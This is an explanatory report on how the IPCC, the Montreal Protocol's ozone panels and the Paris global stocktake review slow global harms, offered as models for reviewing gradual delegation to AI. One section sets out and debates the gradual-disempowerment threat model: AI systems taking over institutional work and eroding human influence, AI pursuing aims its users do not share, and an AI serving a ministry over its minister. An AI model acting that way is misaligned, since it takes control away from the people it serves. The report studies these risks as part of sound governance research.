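# Scheduled scientific review of slow global harms: the IPCC, the ozone panels and the global stocktake as models for reviewing delegation to AI

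## What is a slow global harm, and why review it on a schedule?

A slow global harm is damage that builds up from many small contributions across the world, with no single event that marks its start. The best-known cases are climate change and the depletion of the ozone layer. A single car journey or leaking refrigerator has no measurable effect, but great numbers of them over decades warm the planet and thin the ozone layer. Governments have dealt with both problems partly by agreeing to review the evidence at regular intervals, whether or not anything alarming has happened. Some AI researchers now argue that gradually handing work and decisions to AI systems could do similar damage, eroding people's influence over their own institutions without any moment of takeover. Other researchers dispute this. If the concern has some merit, the climate and ozone reviews are an obvious place to look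 for ways to monitor the harm.

### Stock and flow

Economists often describe climate change as a stock-flow problem. The stock is the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, which drives the warming. The flow is the amount that people add each year, which is the part they can control. LSE's *What is meant by ‘stock’ and ‘flow’?* uses the image of a bathtub: the taps are emissions, the water in the tub is the gas in the air, and the level depends on the difference between what runs in and what oceans and plants take out. As a sum:

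stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + inflow − outflow

Suppose the air holds 1,000 units of a gas. People add 40 units in the first year and 2 fewer each year after that, while nature removes 20 every year.

| Year | Inflow | Outflow | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 1,020 |
| 5 | 32 | 20 | 1,080 |
| 10 | 22 | 20 | 1,110 |
| 11 | 20 | 20 | 1,110 |
| 12 | 18 | 20 | 1,108 |
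| 21 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

The inflow falls every year after the first, and the stock goes on rising until the end of year 10. It levels off in year 11, when the inflow has halved and matches the outflow, and it returns to its starting point only at the end of year 21, by which time the inflow is zero. (The steady outflow is a simplification, since the uptake by oceans and plants changes with the concentration, but the bookkeeping is the same.)

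Even people with relevant training get this wrong. In a study published in 2007, Sterman and Booth Sweeney gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a description of how emissions, concentrations and temperature are related. In their answers, 84% had the stock of gas in the atmosphere levelling off while more was still entering than leaving, which is arithmetically impossible. People who make this kind of mistake tend to prefer to "wait and see", because if they think temperature follows emissions at once, they will expect to be able to stop the damage when it becomes bad enough to notice.

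The 2026 figures show how easy the mistake is to make. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports a real fall. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts it at 0.4% and describes the drop in oil use as probably a short-term response to the Iran conflict. But 0.4% is only about 0.15 billion tonnes, and 38.2 billion tonnes still go into the air. Emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use also rose slightly, so the projected total for the year, 43.3 billion tonnes, is higher than the year before.

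### Reviews that fall due and reviews that an accident sets off

Many public inquiries begin with an event. After an aircraft crash, for example, investigators collect the wreckage, and the aviation authority might then change a maintenance rule. This works well for crashes because investigators have something definite to explain and the public wants the explanation. A scheduled review is due on a fixed date, whatever has happened, and reviewers may first have to find out whether there is anything to report.

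Slow harms and emergencies call for different institutions. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for governing AI internationally, sorts existing bodies by function. It puts the IPCC and the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel under "scientific consensus-building", and bodies for stabilisation and emergency response in a separate class.

Institutions built for emergencies can miss harms that never become emergencies. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call this kind of threat a "creeping crisis" and consider it harder to manage than an ordinary crisis. It builds up over a long time, has no clear beginning or end, and may get worse after it seems to have peaked. People may fail to notice it, or they may all agree that it is urgent and still not deal with it fully.

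An emergency service depends on somebody declaring an emergency. In a creeping crisis each year is only a little worse than the last, so an official who held off last year has hardly any more reason to act this year. When the harm does produce an event such as a heatwave, responders deal with the event. They open cooling centres, check on the elderly and stand down when the temperature drops, while the stock of gas that made the heatwave more likely keeps growing. An inquiry that waits for visible damage also starts late, when the stock is already high. In the example above, cuts begun at that point would take ten years to stop the rise.

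When reviews have a fixed date, nobody has to persuade others that this is the year to hold one. The date does not oblige anyone to act on the findings, and historians can reasonably ask whether shocks have changed policy more than assessments have. A schedule can also be too slow for its subject. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, think the traditional panels' reporting cycles would be too slow for AI and call for faster ones.

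### Three regimes

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It has 195 member governments and no treaty of its own. Volunteer authors assess the published research in cycles of roughly five to seven years. Each cycle produces long reports on the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways to cut emissions, followed by a synthesis. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line. No legal text sets deadlines for the reports. The members agree a timetable for each cycle, and in October 2026 their talks on the current one failed.

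The ozone panels, by contrast, work to a schedule set by treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that carry chlorine and bromine into the upper atmosphere, where they destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. Some of these chemicals last for about a century, so they too build up as a stock. Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to assess their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment. Three panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. Each produces a full assessment every four years, which the parties can draw on when they tighten the rules.

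Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, every country writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renews it every five years. Because countries choose their own targets, the plans together may well fall short of the Agreement's temperature goal. Article 14 therefore provides for a global stocktake, a review of collective progress every five years. Governments negotiate a decision at the end of each stocktake and are supposed to take it into account in their next plans. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. The second began in November 2026 and should finish in 2028.

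### Assessment, monitoring and the review of promises

People use the word "review" for three jobs. Assessment means judging what the published research supports and how certain those conclusions are. Monitoring means measuring the same quantity repeatedly, in the same way, to detect changes. Reviewing promises means comparing what governments promised to do with what they have done and with what the goal requires.

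The United Nations committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, does almost nothing but assessment. Its experts evaluate the evidence on radiation and its effects, and other bodies set the safety standards. Velasco and colleagues treat it as the model for later panels and argue that separating assessment from regulation protects scientists' credibility. They also note a drawback, that the committee depends on others to act on its findings.

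On climate, different organisations do the three jobs. The IPCC reviews the science but doesn't take measurements or judge any country's plan. The Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers that no treaty appointed, produces the yearly carbon figures. Governments review their promises in the stocktake, only in aggregate and with IPCC reports as part of the evidence. For ozone, one treaty covers more of the work. It requires the panels, makes each party report its production and trade in the controlled chemicals every year, and lets the parties change the rules at their meetings, although much of the measuring of the air happens outside it.

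The jobs also have different preconditions. Assessment requires a body of research to judge, monitoring requires a unit of measurement, and a review of promises requires that someone has made them.

### Gradual delegation to AI

Gradual delegation to AI is the step-by-step transfer of work and decisions from people and institutions to AI systems. It is not a harm in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. It defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of their civilisation, with no realistic way of ever getting it back.

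Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that delegation could nonetheless lead there. They first ask why large institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately control them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, a company needs workers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. Those who run an institution therefore cannot ignore for long the people whose labour and consent keep it going.

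If AI systems do more and more of that labour and thinking, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to keep them content. Deliberate control will weaken too, because voters and customers will understand less of what goes on and have less to withhold. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more efficiently than human staff did. The economy, culture and the state also affect one another, so companies that no longer need workers can press for laws that suit them, and AI-written media can make the change seem natural. Eventually, people might have no effective say and no way to regain it, even if no AI system rebels or tries to seize power.

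No single step in delegating work to AI would raise an alarm. A tax office, for example, might let a model sort its returns. The office would save money, make fewer mistakes and still be able to go back to the old way if it had to. Ten years later, without anyone having made a reckless decision, the staff who knew the old way might have retired, and the tax code might have grown so complicated that only the model could apply it. In business, competition adds to the pressure to delegate, since a firm that declines may have higher costs than its rivals.

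Evidence on how individuals use AI is only indirectly relevant here. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for "situational disempowerment", in which a person loses an accurate view of reality or acts against their own values. The paper describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent and structural form of the same thing. It also warns against treating deference to a model as a sign of disempowerment in itself, so a count of how often people take a model's advice would be weak evidence of it.

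The main objection to the hypothesis is that its persuasive versions describe some other danger. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, that these versions take one of two forms. In some, the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their users do not share, which is already a familiar worry. In the others, most people lose power but a few keep it. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are human. The dozens of people at the top of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of what was coming, and strong reasons to listen. Davidson guesses that a world in which all humans lose power even though the AI is well aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to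 well-aligned AI could be very good, given how flawed humans are.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that ownership and office give people power only while institutions uphold them. Shares have value because a state enforces property rights. British officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch has very little say over the money. An AI system that runs a ministry might likewise serve the ministry rather than the minister. One objection is that English kings lost their powers through civil war and the threat of revolution, not gradually and quietly. The dispute is unresolved, but on either view most people end up with less influence than they have now.

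Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that they leave out the strikes, political movements and open conflict that new technologies have tended to provoke, and so show a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition. This is a good reason to doubt that events would run smoothly in one direction, but a weaker reason to think that resistance would come in time, because people have to notice a change before they can organise against it.

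Davidson also argues that a gradual harm gives people time to understand it as it unfolds and to respond better than they could today, so most of the work can wait. This is sound if somebody is watching the harm and the steps that lead to it are easy to undo. The students in the bathtub experiment wrongly assumed that the second condition held for carbon dioxide. It may hold better for AI, because a firm can cancel a software contract within months, though finding and training people to do the work again would take much longer.

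## How does the IPCC produce an assessment?

Governments gave the IPCC part of the job of watching the climate. They decide beforehand what its volunteer scientists will write about, can comment on the drafts, and approve the summary at the end, but the scientists decide what goes into the chapters.

### The Panel, the Bureau and the working groups

The Panel consists of government representatives, who meet at least once a year. The IPCC explains that they decide the budget, the work programme and the outline of each report by consensus. For each cycle, they also elect a Bureau of scientists, which advises the Panel on scientific matters and chooses the authors.

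Each of a cycle's three main reports has its own working group. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers cutting emissions. A separate task force writes the methods that countries use to count their emissions. Co-chairs lead each group, and a small office called a technical support unit organises its meetings and tracks drafts and comments. According to the IPCC's *Structure*, the government of the co-chair from a developed country houses the unit and pays for it. The IPCC pays none of the authors. These arrangements keep the IPCC's costs low, but they make it dependent on a few rich governments and on employers who will let their scientists spend years on unpaid work.

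### One report, from outline to final draft

Work on Working Group I's report for the sixth cycle began with a scoping meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2017, and the report came out in August 2021. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate people for the scoping meeting, and those the Bureau selects draft an outline. The Panel then decides whether to produce a report and, if so, agrees its scope, schedule and budget. It approved the outline for this report in September 2017. Authors have to keep to the plan, so a topic that governments leave out at this stage is unlikely to get a chapter later.

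Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors, and in January 2018 the bureaus of the three working groups met to choose the teams. The bureaus must seek a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and veterans. Climate Service Center Germany (2023) counts 234 authors from 66 countries for this report. Of these, 63% were new to the IPCC.

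Each chapter has a few coordinating lead authors, who are responsible for the whole chapter. A larger group of lead authors writes the sections. They can ask other specialists for a passage or a graph. Two to four review editors, who may not write or review that chapter, check that the authors deal properly with comments.

The first draft goes to experts, who normally have eight weeks to respond. The second goes to experts and governments, along with a draft of the summary, and each government sends back a single set of comments. The authors then finish the chapters, and governments comment in writing once more on the summary. For the 2021 report, the IPCC received 23,462 comments on the first draft, 51,387 on the second and 3,158 in the last round. These 78,007 comments, about 333 per author, came from 1,891 experts and 47 governments, fewer than a quarter of the members.

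Reviewers cannot overrule the authors, who remain responsible for the text. But the authors must record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so readers can check how the authors handled any objection.

Authors may use only research available by a fixed date. For the 2021 report, they could use only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January of that year. Without a cut-off, the evidence behind the text would keep changing while reviewers commented on it. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, says in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029* that papers that miss the date can go into later assessments. A report is therefore already about half a year behind the research when it appears, and it falls further behind until the next one.

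IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed papers. They can also use reports from governments, companies or research institutes if they check the quality themselves, but they may not use blogs, social media or broadcasts, and generally may not use newspapers or magazines. The research they cite is overwhelmingly in English. Carbon Brief's *What 13,500 citations reveal about the IPCC’s climate science report* estimates that the 2021 report cited only 11 works in other languages, although IPCC authors may have read others that they did not cite.

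### Approving the summary line by line

The full 2021 report runs to more than 2,000 pages. The Summary for Policymakers is short enough that delegates argue over every sentence. Each sentence appears on a screen, delegates object or propose other words, and the authors say whether the new wording would still match the chapters. If the delegates cannot agree, a smaller group meets separately to find a wording. In 2021 they did this online for the first time, because of the pandemic.

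The IPCC has three levels of endorsement. Governments "approve" a summary line by line. They "adopt" section by section the longer part of a synthesis report, which draws together the findings of an assessment cycle. They "accept" the chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line.

Approval gives governments real but limited influence over the summary. Every statement must be consistent with the chapters, and coordinating lead authors are present to check. Once a working group has approved its summary, the full Panel cannot change it. If the summary's new wording no longer matches a chapter, the authors may amend the chapter but must list the changes in writing. Delegates can still cut or soften a finding that the chapters support, and some have tried to. But a government that took part in the approval cannot easily dismiss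 the findings later as somebody else's opinion.

### The size of the job

The sixth cycle's three main reports were on this scale:

| Report | Authors and review editors | Works cited | Review comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science (2021) | 234 | over 14,000 | 78,007 |
| Impacts and adaptation (2022) | 270 | over 34,000 | 62,418 |
| Cutting emissions (2022) | 278 | over 18,000 | 59,212 |

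Together the authors cited about 66,000 works and dealt with almost 200,000 comments. The 2021 physical-science report drew 43% more comments than the previous one, which received 54,677 according to the IPCC's *Working Group I Fact Sheet* (2014).

For the seventh cycle, the IPCC appointed 664 experts from 111 countries, out of 3,771 nominees. Of these experts, 51% come from developing countries and countries with economies in transition (mainly former communist states). The share was 44% in the sixth cycle and 37% in the fifth, according to Carbon Brief's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists*. The UK and the US still stand out, with 59 and 55 authors respectively, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*.

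According to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, by October 2026 Working Groups I and II were preparing for the review of their first drafts, and Working Group III was finishing its first draft. But governments had failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish the reports.

### Calibrated language

The IPCC gives its several hundred authors fixed terms for expressing uncertainty, so that readers can compare one chapter with another and each report with the last. The current scheme comes from guidance that the IPCC issued for the fifth cycle and kept for the sixth.

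Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its amount, type, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high, based on how far the studies and the experts point to the same conclusion. They use these two ratings to assign a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence is highest when robust evidence is combined with high agreement and lowest when limited evidence is combined with low agreement. No formula covers the combinations in between, and authors have to explain their judgement in the chapter.

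In its sixth assessment, for example, the IPCC expressed high confidence that marine heatwaves had become more frequent, but only medium confidence that they had become longer and more intense (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*).

A level of confidence is not a probability. Where authors can put a number on a finding, from statistics, model runs or a structured survey of experts, they can use a second set of terms:

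| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a very likely outcome is also likely, and authors should pick the most precise term they can defend. They can also state a well-established finding as fact, without a likelihood term.

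The same words apply to estimates. In the sixth assessment, the best estimate of human-caused warming for 2010–2019 was 1.07 °C, with a "likely range" of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. Three statistical methods each gave a 90% range. The authors took the smallest range that covered all three but called it only "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%, to allow for errors the methods might share. No statistical test can determine how large that allowance should be, so the authors had to use their judgement.

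### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC has returned in every cycle to the question of whether people are changing the climate. In its first report, in 1990, it judged that the warming so far was about as large as models predicted, but also about as large as the climate's natural swings. It expected that clear detection would take at least another decade. The later findings were:

| Year | Finding | Probability |
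|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible" human influence on climate | none given |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90%, as the IPCC then defined the term |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | over 90% |
| 2013 | Human influence is "extremely likely" to have been the main cause of that warming | at least 95% |
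| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the air, ocean and land | stated as fact |

Each of these rests on a search for fingerprints, the different patterns that possible causes of warming leave. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Researchers run climate models with natural causes alone and then with human causes added, and see which runs resemble the observations. They also have to estimate how much the climate varies on its own over several decades, because a pattern is evidence only if it stands out from that variation.

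By 1995 modellers had begun to include sulphate particles, which come from burning coal and oil and cool some regions by reflecting sunlight. With them, the models predicted a pattern of warming closer to the observed one. By 2001 the temperature record was longer and showed more warming, researchers had reconstructed a thousand years of temperatures from tree rings and similar traces, and models that included only the effects of the sun and volcanoes could not reproduce the recent warming.

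Satellites and weather balloons still seemed to show less warming in the lower atmosphere than thermometers did at the surface. Researchers traced much of this gap to errors in the satellite and balloon records, which helped raise the finding to "very likely" in 2007. By then they had also detected human influence on ocean heat and on temperatures on every continent except Antarctica. By 2013 they had also detected it in melting snow and ice, rising seas and changes in rainfall. In 2021 the best estimate of human-caused warming was 1.07 °C and the observed warming was 1.06 °C, so almost none of the warming was attributed to natural causes.

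The five words describe different statements, so they can't be read as a rising probability for a single one. In 2001 and 2007 the IPCC was writing about greenhouse gases, and in 2013 about all human influences together, including particles that cool the planet. In 2021 it applied "unequivocal" to the more modest claim that people have warmed the planet, and gave the amount of warming separately, with its own range. Anyone following a slow harm through successive reports has to check that the question has stayed the same.

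No single study settled the matter. The human signal grew as greenhouse gas accumulated, while natural variability stayed roughly the same, and researchers dealt with the objections one by one. The schedule made scientists record how sure they were even when they were not very sure. It did not make detection early, since the concentration of carbon dioxide was already almost a third above its pre-industrial level when the IPCC first wrote "likely". Governments acted sooner, signing the United Nations climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC used even the weaker word "discernible".

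### The Himalayan glacier error

In the 2007 report on impacts, the chapter on Asia put the likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt nearly so fast. The claim came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 magazine article. The date may have been a mistake for 2350, which appears in an older study of the world's glaciers. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had questioned the passage before publication, but the chapter's authors did not follow up properly.

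The IPCC admitted in January 2010 that the authors had not applied its standards of evidence. The claim did not appear in the Summary for Policymakers, and the finding that glaciers are shrinking did not rest on it. But it was a gross error that had stood for more than two years, even though the rules already contained safeguards that should have caught it.

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, which the world's science academies had created to advise international bodies, for an independent review. In its report that August, the Council said it thought the assessment process had worked well overall, but it wanted stronger management, firmer review editors, clearer rules on sources outside the journals and a policy on conflicts of interest. It also criticised authors' use of calibrated language. In the 2007 summary on impacts, they had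 expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to test.

The Panel took nearly two years to act on all this, finishing in June 2012, according to IPCC (2012). It tightened the rules on literature and review editors, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that covers everyone from the chair to support unit staff, and issued the guidance on uncertainty that authors now follow.

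The IPCC has also had a protocol for correcting errors since May 2011. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, but it must be one that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so new research and differences of opinion do not qualify. The current co-chairs consult the people who wrote the chapter. If the writers deny the error, two Bureau members and at least one other expert review the passage. If that does not settle the dispute, the chair appoints at least three people who had no part in the chapter. If they cannot bring everyone to agree, the IPCC can in some cases publish a "contested erratum", a notice that the dispute exists and must wait for a later assessment.

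The protocol should help the IPCC correct mistakes faster once somebody has reported them. The safeguards before publication are much the same as in 2007. Reviewers have to notice the problem, and review editors have to make sure that the authors respond. IISD reports that the IPCC maintains no assessment of this kind can be completely free of errors.

### Between the assessments

Eight years passed between the physical-science reports of 2013 and 2021. Special reports fill part of such a gap. Each covers one subject and goes through the same stages, including line-by-line approval. The sixth cycle had three, on warming of 1.5 °C, land, and the oceans and ice. The oceans and ice report had 104 authors, who assessed 6,981 studies and received 31,176 comments, according to Climate Service Center Germany. The seventh cycle has one, on cities, due in early 2027.

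Even a special report takes two years or more. Since 2023 a group of scientists, including both co-chairs of Working Group I in the sixth cycle, has therefore published an annual paper, *Indicators of Global Climate Change*. They apply the sixth assessment's methods to new data, and other scientists review the result, but no government has to approve it. The journal received the 2026 paper on 14 April and published it on 11 June. These are some of its figures:

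| Indicator | Sixth assessment | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused warming | 1.07 °C (2010–2019) | 1.24 °C (2016–2025) |
| Carbon dioxide in the air, parts per million | 410.1 (2019) | 425.6 (2025) |
| Heat the planet gains minus heat it loses, watts per square metre | 0.79 (2006–2018) | 1.12 (2013–2025) |
| Greenhouse gas emissions, billion tonnes a year of CO₂ equivalent | 55.9 (2010–2019) | 54.6 (2015–2024) |
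| Days of marine heatwave a year | 36 (2007–2016) | 58 (2016–2025) |

Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C for the single year 2025. It is increasing by about 0.27 °C a decade and at that rate would reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

Emissions have risen, although the table shows a fall. Researchers have since revised their data and methods, and on the new basis the average for 2010–2019 was 53.5 billion tonnes. To guard against this kind of confusion, Forster and colleagues recalculate some of the old periods with the new methods. For warming in 2010–2019 they again get 1.07 °C, so the increase to 1.24 °C is real. But for the single year 2017 they get 1.12 °C, where the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C gave 1.0 °C.

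The yearly papers also update the remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. Of the 1.5 °C, people had already used up 1.24 °C on average over 2016–2025, and Forster and colleagues expect other gases and particles to account for another 0.10 °C. Every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 °C. Counting from the middle of that decade, the budget is therefore

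(1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10) ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 356 billion tonnes.

People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and the calculation sets aside another 7 billion for effects such as thawing permafrost. That leaves about 136 billion tonnes, published as 130 billion, presumably because of rounding. At current emissions, the budget would last a little more than three years. The sixth assessment had put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. Most of the drop since then comes from carbon dioxide emissions, but about 100 billion tonnes comes from better models of the other gases and particles.

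All this depends on continuous measurement. The 2026 paper draws on more than 40 global datasets. Forster and colleagues warn that funding cuts and political decisions threaten several of the sources, including planned American satellites, weather balloons and the ocean instruments that track how much heat the planet is storing.

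## How do the ozone panels lead to changes in the rules?

The ozone panels report to the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who can tighten its binding limits based on the panels' findings. Two articles of the Protocol connect the reports to the limits. The IPCC, by contrast, reports to governments that have to act through another body, usually the United Nations climate talks.

### The treaty text

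Article 6 requires an assessment every four years, based on the available "scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". The parties decide who sits on the expert panels and what they examine, and the panels then have a year to report. In practice the parties have kept permanent panels instead of convening new ones each time.

Under Article 2(9), the parties may respond to an assessment by changing the size or timing of the cuts for substances that the Protocol already covers. Such a change is called an adjustment. The Secretariat must send the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that decides on it, and the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote. The proposal then passes if two-thirds of the parties present and voting support it, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present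 and voting.

If 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority of 100 votes, including at least 51 from developing countries and 26 from developed ones. A proposal supported by 85 developing and 15 developed countries would reach two-thirds but fail because too few developed countries support it. Under the original 1987 rule, the countries in the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This favoured the largest users, most of them rich. The parties replaced that test in the London amendment of 1990.

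An adjustment binds every party already subject to the controls on that substance, including any that voted against it. Unless the parties decide otherwise, it takes effect six months after the UN, as the treaty's depositary, notifies them. An amendment is slower because each country has to ratify it.

| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Cuts and dates for substances already covered | Anything in the Protocol, including which substances it covers |
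| Whom it binds | All parties already subject to those controls | Only parties that ratify it |
| When it takes effect | Normally six months after notification | Once enough parties have ratified (20 for the London, Copenhagen and Kigali amendments) |
| Vote if consensus fails | Two-thirds, with a majority of each group of countries | Two-thirds of the parties present and voting |

In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not harm ozone. This required an amendment because the Protocol did not yet cover HFCs. Nearly ten years later, 173 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), an account of the parties' preparatory talks that July.

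The parties have never voted on an adjustment or anything else. They came close in July 2026, when they had to settle the membership of the committee that examines non-compliance, but they approved the members by acclamation. It is therefore hard to tell how much the voting rule matters. The rule probably makes lone objectors more willing to compromise, because they know the others could outvote them.

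### The three panels

The Scientific Assessment Panel has four co-chairs, who recruit a much larger group of volunteers for each report. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), hosted by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is the panel's tenth major report. About 230 scientists from 30 countries wrote or reviewed it. The report went through four drafts, and more than 100 outside reviewers sent over 3,500 comments on the first, far fewer than the IPCC's 2021 report received.

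Governments suggest experts and set the questions, but they do not approve the text. At a five-day meeting in Geneva in July 2022, 74 people went through the executive summary line by line. They were the steering committee, authors, reviewers and other invited experts. Government delegates review an IPCC summary in the same way, but here no delegation could insist on weaker wording. Governments decide afterwards whether to change the controls.

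The parties gave the panel eight instructions for the 2022 report. These included comparing reported emissions with those inferred from measurements of the air, and assessing how reflecting sunlight to cool the planet would affect ozone, to which the panel devoted a new chapter. The parties also asked the panels to alert them to any significant development that deserved their attention, so the scientists can raise matters that nobody has asked about. WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) describes how the science panel's co-chairs bring such matters to the parties' meetings.

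The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel examines what happens when more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. Its members include specialists in skin cancer, eye disease, crops, ocean life and the weathering of plastics. They publish a full report every four years and shorter updates in between.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) considers whether users of a chemical can do without it, how soon and at what cost. Much of its work takes place in its technical options committees. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) counts five, covering refrigeration and air conditioning, foams, fire suppression, the fumigant methyl bromide, and medical and chemical uses. Governments nominate the experts. The parties appoint the co-chairs of the panel and its committees, and the committees' co-chairs choose the other members.

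Many of those members work for companies that make or use the chemicals, or that sell replacements. A refrigeration engineer may know from tests, long before anyone publishes the result, that a substitute gas ruins the seals in existing compressors. But the engineer's employer may also gain from the committee's advice, since a manufacturer of the old chemical would like the committee to conclude that it is hard to replace, and a manufacturer of the new one would like the opposite.

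TEAP deals with conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. Members serve as individuals, regardless of who nominated them or pays their salaries. They declare their employment and financial interests every year, and someone with a direct stake in a question may have to withdraw from the discussion. Each committee also includes users, academics and people from rival firms, so somebody is likely to challenge a self-serving claim. These measures don't remove bias, and outsiders cannot easily check judgements based on unpublished company tests. The parties accept these limits because they would otherwise have to set phase-out dates without knowing whether the substitutes work.

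TEAP also reports every year. It normally issues a progress report in the spring, governments question its members at a working group in the summer, and the parties take decisions in the autumn. Some of those decisions are about essential-use exemptions, which a country can request if it still needs a banned chemical. The experts check whether the use is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and whether a feasible alternative exists. For years, the parties granted these exemptions for asthma inhalers that contained CFCs. Because the parties can deal with hard cases in later years, they can set a strict deadline before every user has a substitute.

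### One unit for many gases

The Protocol covers dozens of chemicals that differ greatly in how much damage they do. To add them up, the parties use ozone depletion potential (ODP), which compares each gas with CFC-11, once common in insulating foam:

ODP = ozone destroyed by emitting 1 kg of the gas ÷ ozone destroyed by emitting 1 kg of CFC-11

The treaty lists CFC-12 with an ozone-depleting potential (ODP) of 1, the refrigerant HCFC-22 with 0.055 and the fire-fighting gas halon-1301 with 10. So 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 count as 55 ODP tonnes, while 10 tonnes of halon-1301 count as 100. The limits apply to groups of similar chemicals, so a country can use more of one CFC if it uses correspondingly less of another.

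ODP describes the effect of an emission over its whole life. To judge how much danger the ozone layer is in at a given time, scientists use equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). It combines all the long-lived chlorine and bromine gases in one figure:

EESC = sum of (n × f × c) for the chlorine gases + α × sum of (n × f × c) for the bromine gases

Here n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule, and c is the gas's concentration when the air entered the stratosphere. The term f is the fraction of the gas that has broken down and released its atoms by the time the air reaches the region in question. Air takes about three years on average to reach the middle latitudes of the stratosphere and more than five to reach the poles. The factor α, about 60, accounts for bromine destroying far more ozone per atom than chlorine.

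The following figures are for the middle latitudes, with rounded concentrations from around 2020 in parts per trillion:

| Gas | c | n | f | Weight | Contribution to EESC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 225 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 317 |
| CFC-12 | 500 | 2 | 0.23 | 1 | 230 |
| Halon-1301 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.28 | 60 | 55 |

The air holds about 150 times as much CFC-12 as halon-1301, yet the halon contributes almost a quarter as much to the total. A policy based on tonnes alone would overlook the halon.

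### Comparing policies by recovery date

The benchmark for recovery is 1980, before the Antarctic ozone hole became obvious. Scientists project EESC assuming that countries follow the current rules, and note the year it returns to its 1980 value. They then remove one source of emissions, repeat the calculation and see how much earlier EESC returns to that value.

If EESC were falling by 5 parts per trillion a year as it approached the 1980 value, a measure that lowered it by 20 parts per trillion would bring recovery forward by 20 ÷ 5 = 4 years. Because the decline is slow by then, even a fairly small source of emissions can delay recovery by several years.

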